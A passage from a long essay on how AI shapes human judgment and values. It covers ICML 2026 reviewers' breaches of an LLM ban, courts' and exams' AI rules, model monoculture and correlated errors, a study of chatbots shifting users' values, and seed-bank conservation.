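The organisers marked the papers in ways that human readers wouldn't notice but that could leave traces in a review written by an LLM. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports 795 reviews with such traces, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. Of these, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", whom authors had nominated from among themselves in return for having their own papers reviewed. The organisers rejected the 497 papers linked to those 398 reviewers.

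They described the 795 reviews as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews written under Policy B. Of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under Policy A, about 1.5% had traces.

The 1.5% figure is a lower bound on violations. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the marks may catch only careless reviewers who give the whole paper to an LLM and copy out its answer. A reviewer could remove the marks or rewrite the answer, and people knew about the method for almost the entire review period. The marks also didn't always work, although in tests most models left a trace more than 80% of the time. If the marks missed a fifth of the careless cases, the true share of those cases would still be only about 1.9%. Most violations probably took other forms, such as asking an LLM to explain a proof or tidy a paragraph.

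Two other measures suggest that violations were much more common:

| Measure | AI use found under Policy A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | 1.5% of reviews | Miss most kinds of use |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers | About 7% of all reviewers took part |
| Pangram, a detector of AI-written text | 52% of reviews | Detectors can mistake polished human writing for AI's |

The survey excluded people the organisers had already caught. The Pangram figure comes from 500 reviews by people the organisers had randomly assigned to Policy A, and it includes reviews that Pangram classed as a mix of human and AI writing. None of the three figures is a reliable rate, but together they make it hard to believe that almost everyone complied.

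Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful LLM use often blamed their workload or said they didn't know what was allowed. The limits were less clear under Policy B, where 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy expressly forbade. One reviewer admitted that they had perhaps been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

### Did the ban change anyone's judgment?

ICML also ran a randomised trial. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed Policy B, the organisers moved a random tenth to Policy A. They accepted 27.0% of the papers they moved and 26.5% of the rest. On a scale from 1 to 6, the moved papers scored 3.31 on average and the rest scored 3.32. Reviews were about 7% longer for the papers left under Policy B.

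A second part of the trial took reviewers who would accept either policy and randomly assigned each to one of them. It compared the scores that 940 papers received from reviewers under each policy. Reviewers under Policy B scored papers 0.002 points higher on average (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

It is tempting to conclude that AI doesn't affect what reviewers think of a paper. But the trial compared two policies, and many people under the ban used AI anyway. If the policy affected scores only by changing who used AI, then

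effect of using AI = effect of the policy ÷ (share using AI under B − share using AI under A)

The answer depends heavily on which measure of use goes into the formula:

| Measure of use | Under A | Under B | Plausible effect of AI use on a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 22.5% | 91.5% | −0.10 to +0.10 |
| Pangram | 52% | 65% | −0.52 to +0.55 |

These ranges are rough because they ignore uncertainty about the shares themselves, and the survey covered more than the randomised reviewers. The estimated effect is negligible using the survey, which counts any AI use, even checking a definition, but could be half a point using Pangram, which detects AI writing in the review itself. Half a point is large when papers' average scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The trial is therefore good evidence that letting reviewers use AI for minor help does little to average scores, but weak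 evidence about what happens when an LLM writes the review.

An average can also hide a change in taste. Suppose half of 200 papers are bold but rough, and the other half are careful but modest. Reviewers without AI accept 35 of the bold papers and 19 of the careful ones, while reviewers with AI accept 19 of the bold papers and 35 of the careful ones. Both groups accept 27% of papers, but they favor different kinds of work. Kim and colleagues could check for this by comparing the kinds of papers each group scored highly among the 940.

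AI could also influence the decisions in other ways. ICML told area chairs not to use generative AI in their work "in any form", although Kim and colleagues write that area chairs received no specific guidance. Of 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 had used an LLM, and nearly half of those who described their use had used it to synthesise reviewers' opinions. AI may also have influenced the papers. Before submissions closed, the organisers were planning to offer authors an LLM's feedback on their drafts, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. Even if a reviewer fully complied with Policy A, she could have read a paper that AI helped to write, and an area chair could have used AI to summarise her review.

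### Courts in Kerala and New South Wales

In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, India, issued rules on AI use for the judges and staff of its district courts. According to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*, judges may not use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, and they should avoid cloud services such as ChatGPT. They may use approved tools under human supervision for tasks like scheduling.

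The rules mainly protect confidentiality and accountability. A cloud service could expose litigants' personal details, and the judge is fully responsible for what a judgment contains. *'AI Tools Not Be Used To Arrive At Judgments'* (Jennath, 2025) adds that the court was worried about eroding trust in judicial decisions.

Gujarat's High Court adopted a similar policy in April 2026. In June, India's Supreme Court published draft regulations that would prohibit using AI to reach decisions (Bakshi, 2026, *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*).

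Kerala's courts must record every use of AI and how somebody checked the result. Those records could show how well judges comply, but no published count of breaches seems to exist. Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts* reports that a trial court elsewhere in India cited fake judgments generated by AI. In a February 2026 order about the case, the Supreme Court warned that basing a decision on such judgments would amount to misconduct.

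Even a judge who obeys these rules may rely on AI's account of the law. The Indian Express' *Gujarat High Court issues AI policy; bans use in decision-making* reports that Gujarat lets judges use AI to find precedents and to extract the legal principle that decided an earlier case. Judges must do the reasoning themselves, but the precedents AI finds and the way it summarises them can determine the outcome of a close case before that reasoning begins.

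A practice note of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, Australia, in effect since 3 February 2025, bars the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references. Each document must state that AI was not used in this way. Lawyers may still use AI for some work, such as preparing chronologies. The court wants evidence to reflect what the witness knows, in words that AI has not strengthened or softened.

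This is closer than the Indian rules to protecting a person's own view from AI. But compliance depends largely on the declaration, and there seems to be no published estimate of how many declarations are false. Even an honest declaration covers only the document. A woman in a dispute over her father's care could spend weeks asking a chatbot whether her brother had behaved badly, then write her affidavit herself and truthfully say so, even if the chatbot had changed how she remembers the quarrel.

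### Handwritten exams

A chatbot can pass many exams, so an exam taken with one may not show what the student has learned. In the United Kingdom, pupils take most of their GCSE and A-level papers supervised and offline, under common rules set by the Joint Council for Qualifications. American universities have revived the blue book, a booklet for handwritten answers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that blue book sales at the University of California, Berkeley's campus store had risen by 80% in two years.

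Supervision makes these bans easier to enforce than ICML's. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to unsupervised online psychology exams at the University of Reading, under the names of 33 invented students. Markers failed to flag 94% of the submissions and, on average, graded the AI answers higher than real students' answers. Invigilators who can see that candidates have only pens and paper don't have to guess who wrote an answer, although some candidates still smuggle in phones.

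An exam room keeps AI out for only a few hours, and a trial in Turkey found that earlier use of AI can still affect students' results. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 high-school students a GPT-4 chatbot while they practised mathematics, then tested everyone without it. Students who had used a version much like ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam than students who had practised without a chatbot. A second version, designed to give hints instead of answers, largely avoided the loss.

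Because nobody could use AI during the exam, it showed how AI had already affected them. This suggests a more modest use for AI-free procedures in measuring values. People who answer questions in a supervised room may not be a reference population, but supervision can ensure that they give their own answers rather than a chatbot's.

### A magazine's ban

In 2023 the technology magazine Wired published a policy against running stories with AI-generated or AI-edited text, except when the use of AI was the point of the story. Writers could still try AI for research and ideas. The ban protects readers' trust that a person reported the story and chose how to tell it.

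In 2025 Wired discovered that it had probably broken its own rule by accidentally publishing AI-generated text. It removed a feature about couples who married inside video games, which a freelancer had submitted under the name Margaux Blanchard. Other publications removed articles under the same byline. Wired admitted that it hadn't fact-checked the feature properly, and said that two AI-detection tools had classified the text as probably human-written.

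One embarrassing case is weak evidence of how often staff writers break the policy. But it shows how a newsroom that obeys its own ban can still publish AI-generated material, because much of what it prints begins with freelancers, press officers and sources. An editor who never uses a chatbot also relies on those people to know what is going on in the world.

### Bans made for other reasons

None of these rules seems to have been designed to protect human values from AI's influence. Gujarat's policy comes closest. It says that human judgment, guided by "conscience, reason, law, and constitutional values, must remain inviolate", according to The Indian Express' *Gujarat HC releases policy on use of AI in judiciary*. But this concerns who should decide a case. The policy contains no plan to find out whether judges' consciences are changing, or to compare them with anyone else's.

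Some ICML reviewers had similar concerns. Among those who explained why they hadn't used an LLM, 22% wanted to preserve their independent judgment or responsibility, and a few worried that reviews would lose their diversity of perspectives. Far more, 62%, mentioned the rules.

The purpose of a ban affects how long it will last. If a court bans ChatGPT only to protect confidential files, it can lift the ban once it has a secure system. Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms* reports that judges in the United Kingdom use Microsoft's Copilot inside the judiciary's own secure environment. Kerala itself has made an AI transcription tool mandatory for recording witnesses' evidence, according to Sakshi Post's *Kerala HC goes digital, AI set to transform court processes*. Institutions can also hold people accountable without a ban. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, let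 reviewers use LLMs in 2026 if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. A researcher who planned to observe an AI-free institution for twenty years would therefore be relying on a rule that its makers might have good reason to drop within a few years.

### Juries, cardinals and citizens' assemblies

Some institutions protect an entire discussion from outside influence. This looks more promising as a reference for values because the participants have to argue about what is fair or wise. The rules are usually much older than AI. In England and Wales, a juror who researches a case during the trial commits a crime, and this would include research with a chatbot. Judges occasionally sequester a jury, keeping its members together and away from news and visitors, but in most trials jurors go home every evening.

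These rules protect the verdict from information that the parties had no chance to challenge, but they can't remove what jurors absorbed before the trial. Pew found that 51% of American adults never use a chatbot. If a court drew 12 jurors at random from all adults, about one jury in 3,200 would consist entirely of non-users.

The papal conclave of 2025 was far more isolated than an ordinary jury. On 7 May, 133 cardinals gave up their phones and entered the Sistine Chapel, while the Vatican jammed mobile signals. Rules that John Paul II issued in 1996 forbade them to communicate with anyone outside or follow the news. This isolation was meant to keep outsiders from learning about the voting or interfering with it. The cardinals elected Leo XIV the next day.

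The cardinals were sealed off for little more than a day. Pope Francis had died on 21 April, so they had more than two weeks beforehand to read and talk. A cleric told Politico that some of them had watched *Conclave*, a 2024 thriller about a fictional papal election, to learn how a real one worked. Nobody has reported that any of them asked a chatbot about the candidates, but if they had, sealing them off later wouldn't have undone its influence on them.

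Sealing participants off for several weeks might let any temporary effects of AI fade, but it would exclude people with young children or jobs they couldn't leave, which would bring back self-selection.

Citizens' assemblies solve part of that problem by choosing members by lot. Organisers usually invite a random sample, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes, and draw members from it so that the assembly resembles the population. Members then learn about the topic, discuss it and make recommendations. An assembly could represent the public far better than an Amish district or a group of refusers. A parliament that convenes one can also give it a recognised role.

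Citizens' assemblies held before late 2022, such as Ireland's on abortion in 2016 and 2017, did all their work without chatbots because there were none. No assembly since then appears to have banned AI to serve as a comparison. If one did, the learning stage would be hardest to protect, since members depend on briefings from experts who may use AI to write them. Members would also need to avoid chatbots between meetings, and organisers couldn't supervise them at home.

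### The same cases with and without AI

Assigning people at random to panels with and without AI, and giving every panel the same cases, would show what AI does during a discussion. It would miss what AI had already done to the members. Suppose that panels discuss whether grown children have a duty to care for their parents, and that these invented shares of members agree at the end:

| Members | AI in the discussion? | Agree |
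|---|---|---|
| People AI has not influenced | No | 60% |
| AI users | No | 52% |
| AI users | Yes | 48% |

Comparing the two panels of AI users gives an effect of 4 points. The full effect is 12 points, because the users had absorbed the other 8 before the panels began. To measure those 8 points, researchers would need the panel in the first row, and banning AI from a room doesn't produce people like those on that panel.

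The smaller comparison, between panels that use AI and panels that don't, is still worth making. A government should know whether AI changes decisions about bail or benefits before it lets panels use it. Researchers should compare more than average verdicts. They could also check whether panels with AI reach the same conclusion more often, give different reasons, or lose minority views sooner.

Existing experiments come close to this design. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested an AI system that drafts statements of a group's common ground. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. But participants compared the two kinds of statement, so the study doesn't show what views a group would have held if it had never read the AI's draft.

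*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a virtual assembly that the same team ran with a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom. The assembly met for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Members wrote their opinions and later criticised a draft, and the AI used both to write revised statements. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so a future assembly could easily copy the format and have some groups draft their own statements.

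*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) separates preparation from discussion. Participants first reflected on a policy with an AI's help, reflected on it without AI, or watched an irrelevant video. They then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three, and all members of a group had prepared the same way. Topics included live facial recognition and federal funding for public broadcasting. This design can show how AI use before a discussion affects the discussion, whereas juries and conclaves can't control for earlier AI use. But it covers only influence from minutes earlier, and participants may have used chatbots for years.

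The researchers tried to give every group at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy. They failed in 17% of the groups that discussed facial recognition and 53% of those that discussed broadcasting. Panels on values would probably have the same difficulty, which matters because people who already agree have little to deliberate about.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reviews other experiments and argues for using AI to support deliberation, provided that people contribute the opinions and reach the conclusions themselves. That condition protects their right to decide, but they can still be steered without noticing. Few players in the picture-guessing experiment, for example, noticed the chatbot's choice of words. Organisers could check for such steering by comparing a group's conclusions with those of a panel that works without AI.

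A 2026 trial at another conference, NeurIPS, should provide more evidence on peer review. Kim and colleagues report that it assigns reviewers to work without AI, with an LLM they can use freely, or with one that guides them through set steps. Reviewers opted in, so the results may not apply as well to those who didn't. But volunteers may be more likely to follow their instructions than ICML's reviewers were, which would make the comparison between groups clearer.

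Experiments from before 2022 also allow human judgments to be compared with those of AI. In a study published in 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave about thirty American federal judges a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. The judges' decisions depended more on how sympathetic the defendant seemed than on precedent. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o for *Judge AI* (2025), and it followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

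If judges today decided that case without AI and cared less about the defendant than the earlier judges had, that would be weak evidence that working with AI had changed them, because thirty judges is a small sample and the profession may have changed for other reasons. A closer comparison would also have judges who rarely use AI decide the same case.

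## Using several AI models instead of one

A ban requires people to go without AI for at least one task. A less demanding proposal is to let everyone use AI but have different people use different models. No single company's product would then shape everybody, and researchers could look for a model's influence by comparing its users with those of other models. If users of one chatbot came to think differently about family duty from similar people who used another, at least one of the chatbots would probably have changed its users' minds.

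The opposite of this arrangement is a monoculture, in which many people or institutions rely on the same AI model or very similar ones. The number of models matters less than how much they differ, since a hundred models that all make the same mistakes offer little protection.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

In farming, a monoculture is risky because one disease can destroy the whole crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that relying on one algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. In its model, two employers each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each employer can rank the applicants with its own reviewer or with an algorithm that gives both employers the same ranking. They then hire in random order, each taking the highest applicant on its list who is still available.

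Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the result under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice is still better on average than its runner-up. Second, the employer who hires second does better if the first employer was less accurate. Under these conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the reviewers that each employer does better to use, whatever the other does. But both employers do worse when both use it than when neither does.

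For example, suppose that three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either employer. In one of the paper's ranking models, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order. Suppose each such pair makes it 2 times less likely for a reviewer and 2.15 times less likely for the algorithm. The model then gives these results:

| | Each employer uses its own reviewer | Both use the algorithm |
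|---|---|---|
| Chance that a ranking puts the best applicant first | 57.1% | 59.5% |
| Chance that neither employer hires the best applicant | 11.6% | 12.9% |
| Average total worth of the two people hired | 2.48 | 2.47 |

If both employers use the same algorithm and it ranks the best applicant last, neither hires her. With separate reviewers, one may notice her even if the other doesn't. But an employer that went back to its own reviewer while its rival kept the algorithm would do very slightly worse, so neither has a reason to switch.

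In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, a loss of under 1%. In another example, the loss is about 4%. They can also construct much worse cases, but under a different standard ranking model, monoculture has no effect. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in the hiring markets it models, monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

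The theorem also assumes that employers compete for the same people. Two women who ask a chatbot about caring for their fathers don't compete for its answer, so a more accurate adviser would help both. With values too, though, a second adviser is useful mainly when it catches something the first one missed.

### Counting independent opinions

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much several advisers are worth together. Suppose n equally accurate advisers estimate the same quantity, and their errors have an average correlation of r. If the errors were independent, averaging the estimates would divide the variance of the error by n. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the average is only as accurate as it would be with this many independent advisers:

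effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten models correlated at 0.6 count as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6, independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Here that limit is about 1.7.

| Average correlation (r) | 3 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
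| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula can still overstate the value of a group of models, because correlation is unaffected by an error that is the same on every question. If ten models each overestimate every answer by five points, and their remaining errors are independent, the formula counts them as ten advisers even though their average is still five points too high.

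### Errors that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random guessing. Among 71 models on another, it happened 60% of the time, compared with an expected 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

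Models are less reliable at checking each other when they make the same errors. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Three papers from 2026 estimate how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models pick out software that involves cryptography. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 fairly small models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up.

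| Study | Opinions | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |

Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer to each of 1,000 questions. All nine models were wrong on 51 of them, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Equally accurate independent voters would have reached about 94%. Kohli's effective numbers for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8 on this and two similar sets of questions, which suggests that people share errors too, but fewer than the models do.

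Letting models discuss a question doesn't necessarily help. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, when copies of the same model debated for three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93%, but their shared error hardly changed. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy did 6.6% better than teams of copies, though no mixture beat the most accurate model.

Some useful disagreement remains between models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and for 98.4% of questions at least one model gave the right answer. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. An answer key shows when a dissenting model is right about the law, but moral questions have no such key, so a vote could discard the only good answer without anybody finding out.

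Companies have since released more capable models than most of those in these studies. If more accurate models still make more similar errors, the newest models may be even less independent of one another, but these results can't confirm that.

### Is there an artificial hivemind?

Questions about values rarely have one right answer, so studies of open-ended requests are more relevant. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used software to score how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3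 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic. They found that even answers expressing different ideas had similarity scores of about 0.7 when they responded to the same request. However, pairs of answers to the same request in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs known to express different ideas, so some excess similarity remained. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but don't claim there isn't one.

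They also point out that Jiang and colleagues never compared the models with people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made the same comparison since antiquity, so a sample of human answers might be just as repetitive. The team tried to collect such a sample online but left it out because they suspected that LLMs had written most of it. Supervising participants in a room without AI could have ensured that the answers were their own.

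A 2025 study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, which Kim and colleagues cite, found that LLMs' answers on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that models are less varied than people, but the size of the difference is uncertain and may depend on how people phrase their requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write like a poet known for startling images, answers became more varied on the study's main measures, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

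### Three chatbots and one direction

Models could give similar answers and still affect their users differently. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Hasibur Rahman, Malak Sadek and Smit Desai tested whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini move people's values in the same direction. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to four groups of 50. Three groups each talked with a different chatbot, and the control group read a fixed text compiled from the output of all three models.

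The experiment had three rounds. In each, participants read a real person's dilemma, wrote advice of at least 30 words, and answered 19 questions about their own values. In one dilemma, a man had a better job offer in another city, but his partner preferred to stay. In another, a 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours from home but provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

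Only the second round involved AI. Participants exchanged messages with their chatbot for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any value.

The main outcome was the weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the weight they gave to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. Immediately after the conversation, this score had risen by more in all three chatbot groups than in the control group:

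| Chatbot | Extra rise, on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6 | Size in standard deviations (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Most of the shift came from people rating personal success and power as more important. Their ratings of concern for others changed little. By the third round, which involved no AI, the chatbot groups differed from the control group by −0.06 to +0.08, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

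The control group also read AI text, so the figures measure what a conversation adds to reading and leave out any effect the text had on everyone. The chatbot groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second round, so extra time to think may explain part of the shift. No group discussed the dilemma with a person. If doing so would also have made people think more about personal success, the shift may come from conversation in general and not from AI.

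The similarity between the chatbots is also weaker evidence of monoculture than it looks, partly because all three had the same instructions and received the same opening question. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more between them, so one chatbot might have had a noticeably larger effect than another. Still, because people were randomly assigned, talking with each chatbot probably did move them temporarily towards personal values.

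### Using one chatbot's users to check another's

Suppose that every model shifts its users' views by a common amount C, and that models A and B add shifts of their own, a and b. Comparing the two groups of users gives

(C + a) − (C + b) = a − b

Comparing users of two AI models hides any shift the models have in common, however large it is. In the experiment, the ChatGPT group shifted by 0.43 points relative to the control group. A researcher who used the Gemini group as the reference population instead would have found a difference of about 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. The error is as large as if nearly three quarters of ChatGPT's effect had spread to a reference group of non-users.

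Checking whether people are becoming more alike might not reveal a common shift either. If everyone's score rises by the same amount, the average moves but the differences between people stay the same. Rahman, Sadek and Desai found that participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but found no sign that the participants' advice, or the ranking of their values, had converged.

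### When AI makes ideas more varied

AI can sometimes widen the range of ideas people come up with. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tyre. Participants first saw examples from earlier participants in the same condition, and in some conditions also from ChatGPT. Groups that saw many AI examples produced more varied ideas than groups that saw none, and the variety of their ideas grew faster, but the ideas were no more creative on average. Seeing only a few AI examples had no effect on variety or how fast it grew.

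Participants without AI examples saw only what others in their own condition had written, so ChatGPT may have increased variety mainly by bringing in outside ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that other studies have found less variety when people actively brainstorm with AI. Their own participants only looked at AI ideas, many came from online groups interested in AI or creative work, and the model was ChatGPT-3.5, which is now old. The result is still evidence against assuming that any contact with AI makes people think alike. But ideas for using a tyre aren't moral views, and they could become more varied while everyone's moral views shift in the same direction.

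### Models for different communities

Training models on the writings of different communities or traditions can make them differ more. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Shangbin Feng and colleagues had a large general model use the outputs of smaller ones trained on text from particular communities. A user who asked about an ageing parent could then see answers from several traditions instead of one blended reply. Rav Dicta, the chatbot that draws on Jewish religious sources, similarly serves a single tradition.

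How different such a model is depends on what it was built from. Kosher.Chat, for example, could refuse to discuss forbidden topics but keep many of the habits of OpenAI's underlying model on permitted ones. Developers usually adapt an existing model because training one from scratch is expensive and requires far more text than most communities have written. A model trained only on archives from before chatbots would at least have learned nothing from AI output.

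Someone must also decide what counts as a community and which writings represent it. Jiang and colleagues observe that much research on serving people with varied values relies on categories fixed in advance, such as demographic group or cultural background, and that fitting models to individuals would avoid stereotypes. But a model fitted closely to each person would not help as a reference population, because it could simply repeat that person's existing views.

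A community's AI model also can't replace the community. It may describe how people in a tradition argued about caring for parents, but it has no experience of caring for parents that would show when the old answer has stopped working.

### What a second model can and cannot check

Comparing several models can reveal a fault that only one of them has. If a company changed its chatbot to favour a political party, the users of rival chatbots would be a good comparison group. Researchers could assign people to chatbots at random without asking anyone to give up AI, which would avoid much of the self-selection and expense of studying abstainers.

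Using separate AI models might also reduce the risk of lock-in. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, dividing 100 users equally between two LLMs would halve the feedback from 1.44 to 0.72, which is below the threshold for lock-in. This works only if neither LLM learns from the other's users or output, and neither gives its remaining users more weight to make up for having fewer.

Influence the models share is much harder to detect, because they all learned from overlapping human text. If three chatbots agree that a daughter should put her career first, that may be because most people think so, because people who think so write more online, or because companies train chatbots in similar ways. Asking a fourth chatbot wouldn't show which explanation is right. Disagreement between models is more informative, since it shows that at least one answer depends on how developers built the model.

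Some effects may not depend on a chatbot's answers. If a woman stops phoning her brother about their father because a chatbot replies sooner, her sense of what the family owes her father may change, whichever chatbot she uses. Researchers could find that effect only by including people who still phone their relatives.

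## Seed banks, crop refuges and archives of older text

Farmers and plant breeders have long guarded against monoculture by keeping other varieties, either as stored seed or as growing crops. Growers of insect-resistant crops also set aside land where pests can survive, to slow the spread of resistance among the pests. Since chatbots arrived, some people have begun to collect older text as a record of how humans wrote without them. These practices are natural models for using a reference population to preserve values, one of the three jobs such a population might do. They are worse models for using one for measurement, because some features that help with preservation would spoil a comparison.

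### The vault on Svalbard

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault opened in 2008 inside a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic. It holds spare copies of seeds from genebanks, the collections that breeders and researchers draw on. Each sample contains about 500 seeds, sealed in foil and stored at −18 °C. The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026) reports that the vault held 1,401,285 samples in June. On 13 October, 21 genebanks added more than 16,000, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026).

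Norway owns the Svalbard vault, but depositors own their seeds. According to Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, only the institution that deposited a box can withdraw or open it. The Cherokee Nation therefore kept control of the seeds it sent in 2020, which came from nine food crops that predate European colonisation.

ICARDA, an international centre for farming in dry regions, was the first depositor to need its seeds back. By its own count, ICARDA sent 116,476 samples from its genebank near Aleppo, Syria, to Svalbard between 2008 and 2014, about 80% of the collection. War then made the genebank impossible to run. ICARDA withdrew 38,073 samples in September 2015, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017), and took back the rest in 2017 and 2019.

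The packets held too few seeds to distribute, so ICARDA's staff grew them in Lebanon and Morocco to produce more. Some species needed isolation cages and bumblebees for pollination. In 2020 the staff expected the work to continue until at least 2030. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* reports that the seeds from the first two withdrawals germinated well. By August 2019 ICARDA had put fresh seed from 42,729 samples back in the vault. The rescue depended on both the frozen seed and an organisation that had survived the war with its staff, funding and knowledge of how to grow each crop.

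Many collections have no such backup. Genebank holdings in Latin America and the Caribbean have shrunk by 15%, and only 14% of collections there have safety duplicates, according to FAO's *Plant Production and Protection*.

### In the freezer and in the field

*In situ conservation* (Bellon, Dulloo and colleagues, 2017) describes stored seed collections as "frozen snapshots", whereas a crop that farmers keep planting continues to respond to weather, pests and the farmers' own choices. One of its examples is pearl millet in the Sahel, which had repeated droughts in the late twentieth century. Researchers compared plants grown from seed collected at the same places 27 years apart. Plants from the later seed were smaller and completed their life cycle sooner, although farmers had not switched to new varieties. Seed stored since the first collection would have missed this adaptation.

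But farmers may stop planting a crop. McLean-Rodríguez, Costich and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic diversity and selection signatures in maize landraces*, traced 66 Mexican families who had given maize to a genebank in 1967. Fifty years later, only 12 still grew traditional varieties. The team compared 13 samples from these families' fields with their stored counterparts and found similar genetic diversity overall, but the farmed maize showed signs of selection at eight places in the genome, perhaps because families had kept choosing wide kernels and large ears.

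Stored seed changes too, because it slowly dies and staff must grow replacements. Each time, chance affects which plants pass on which genes. If N plants produce the next batch, then on average

diversity after regrowing = (1 − 1/2N) × diversity before

where diversity means expected heterozygosity, a standard genetic measure. This is nearly the same formula as the one for random copying in a small Amish district. After ten regrowings from 20 plants, a sample would lose 22% of its diversity, as *SNP Markers and Evaluation of Duplicate Holdings of Brassica oleracea* calculates. With 200 plants it would lose about 2.5%.

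Such losses are common. *Will a plant germplasm accession conserved in a genebank change genetically* cites a review of 26 articles on genebank samples. More than 88% of the articles found some loss of diversity. Cold storage helps because seeds need regrowing less often. A Canadian genebank acquired the 90 barley samples studied in *Measuring the change in deleterious mutation burden of barley germplasm* between 1973 and 1989, and regrew them only once between 1990 and 2016.

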